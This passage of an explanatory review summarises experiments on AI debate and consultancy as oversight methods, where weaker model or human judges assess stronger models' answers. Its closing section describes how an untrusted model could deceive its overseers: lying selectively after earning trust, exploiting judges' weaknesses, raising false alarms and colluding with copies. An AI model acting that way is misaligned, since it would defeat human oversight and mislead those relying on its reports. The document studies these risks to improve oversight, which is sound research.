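A critic can also direct the judge's attention. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. In debate, a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, while consultancy had no critic. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

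This avoids two artificial features of the earlier experiments, since nobody had to defend an assigned answer and the judge saw both the problem and the solution. The judge could not ask questions, because letting the judge ask them had made no significant difference to accuracy in preliminary runs.

Elasky and colleagues measured performance by macro-F1. For wrong solutions, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects and the share of rejected solutions that are wrong. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for right solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

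The table shows how much higher macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy. The last two columns cover only the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, and show how often the judge checked the solution for itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked in consultancy | Judge checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
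| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three pairs improved significantly, but the last two didn't. With simpler instructions for the judge, the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

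According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. Both conditions held for the first three pairs. In the last two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairs, so that advantage alone isn't enough for a critic to help.

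Suppose a critic tells the director that the memo misstates the dose used in the liver test. The director can use that warning without trusting the critic by looking up the dose. They learn very little if they only note that the two models disagree, and they may be worse off if the disagreement replaces a check they would otherwise have made.

In the three successful pairs, the critic helped mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of right solutions they rejected barely changed. Judges who heard only the proposer's defence became more likely to agree with the proposer, whether or not it was right. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap.

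The critic's opening statement provided nearly all of the benefit. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time as judges who saw the full debate. For a single decision, an overseer might therefore ask for one independent critique, check its claims and skip the later rounds. Those rounds could still matter in training, which this experiment didn't test.

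Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as the researchers acknowledge. The same two pairs also failed both conditions, so the experiment can't separate the conditions' effects. But an overseer could test for both conditions beforehand, using questions with known answers, by comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's and reading some verdicts to see whether the judge checks anything.

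### Judges who start with an opinion

Unlike most judges of the science-fiction stories, the 68 people whom Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* already had opinions about the subject. They held mainstream or sceptical views about Covid-19 and judged factual claims about it. GPT-4o supplied the arguments, and the judges could ask questions in both debate and consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

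The overall change was small, but consultants often changed judges' minds, especially when they argued for the right answer. When a judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the judge switched 75 per cent of the time. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge abandoned it 51 per cent of the time, despite being able to ask questions.

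*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, compared human and AI judges on less familiar subjects. Judges chose between two statements about a technology, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded early research into them. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy, and chose again.

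People who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Those who questioned a consultant went from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent, which is no real change. This is further evidence that hearing an opponent helps more than asking questions, but it is weaker than it looks, because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. Each group also had fewer than a hundred people, so the final gap of nine points could easily be due to chance.

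Combining several people's verdicts after a debate worked better. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate after reading it. This did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent afterwards.

The results for model judges were mixed:

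| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

After debate, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could have been due to chance (p = 0.068), but its fall from 84.38 to 76.56 per cent after questioning a consultant was significant. Results from simulations of Zhang and colleagues' review protocol also depended on the models and the task.

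The researchers explain this by arguing that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Most of the model judges probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had little to learn from a debate, and a persuasive case for the wrong answer could make them much less accurate. This fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that debate helped most when it revealed a hidden article, and Elasky and colleagues' condition that the critic must be better than the judge. The study's title is a little too sweeping, because GPT-5.2 did improve.

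The researchers also gave some judges false beliefs through their instructions and had panels of judges discuss the debates. When every judge on a panel was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one (26 against 18 per cent in panels of three). In panels that mixed different models, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a wrong answer, and discussion made the mixed panels of seven more accurate. An overseer who wants a second opinion therefore has some reason to consult different models, although their errors may still be correlated.

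### Lies that the model chooses for itself

In consultancy experiments, the researchers usually decide when the consultant will lie. An untrusted model could choose for itself, and might answer 99 questions honestly to earn the director's trust before lying about the one that determines which drug to test. A judge who always agreed with the model would be right 99 per cent of the time but miss that lie, so average accuracy over unrelated questions doesn't measure this kind of failure.

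Kenton and colleagues came a little closer to testing an untrusted model with open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it thinks is correct. The consultant chose correctly on 71 to 88 per cent of questions, depending on the type of task, and judges were about equally convinced when it was right and when it was wrong. But its wrong answers were honest mistakes, and a model that lied on purpose could lie only on questions where the judge was weak.

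The experiments also mostly used models that had been trained to be honest and helpful and were then told to defend falsehoods. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. Selecting the most persuasive of 16 arguments puts some pressure on the judge, but much less than training a model against that judge for thousands of rounds. The October study cites a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which such training improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

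A model that could plan across many questions could also use one answer to make a later lie more believable, or steer the judge's questions with false alarms. The judge experiments couldn't measure this because the researchers fixed the main question and the possible answers for each session in advance. A judge's follow-up questions could change the conversation, but not which main question came next. Most debates also assigned the two sides opposing answers, so they didn't test whether two copies with a shared aim would choose to cooperate.

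A better test would give one model a hidden aim for a whole series of questions, let it decide when to lie, and score the overseer on the final decision. One group of overseers could choose each question after reading the previous answer, and another could work from a list written in advance. Comparing the groups would show whether being able to follow up helps the overseer more than it helps the model.
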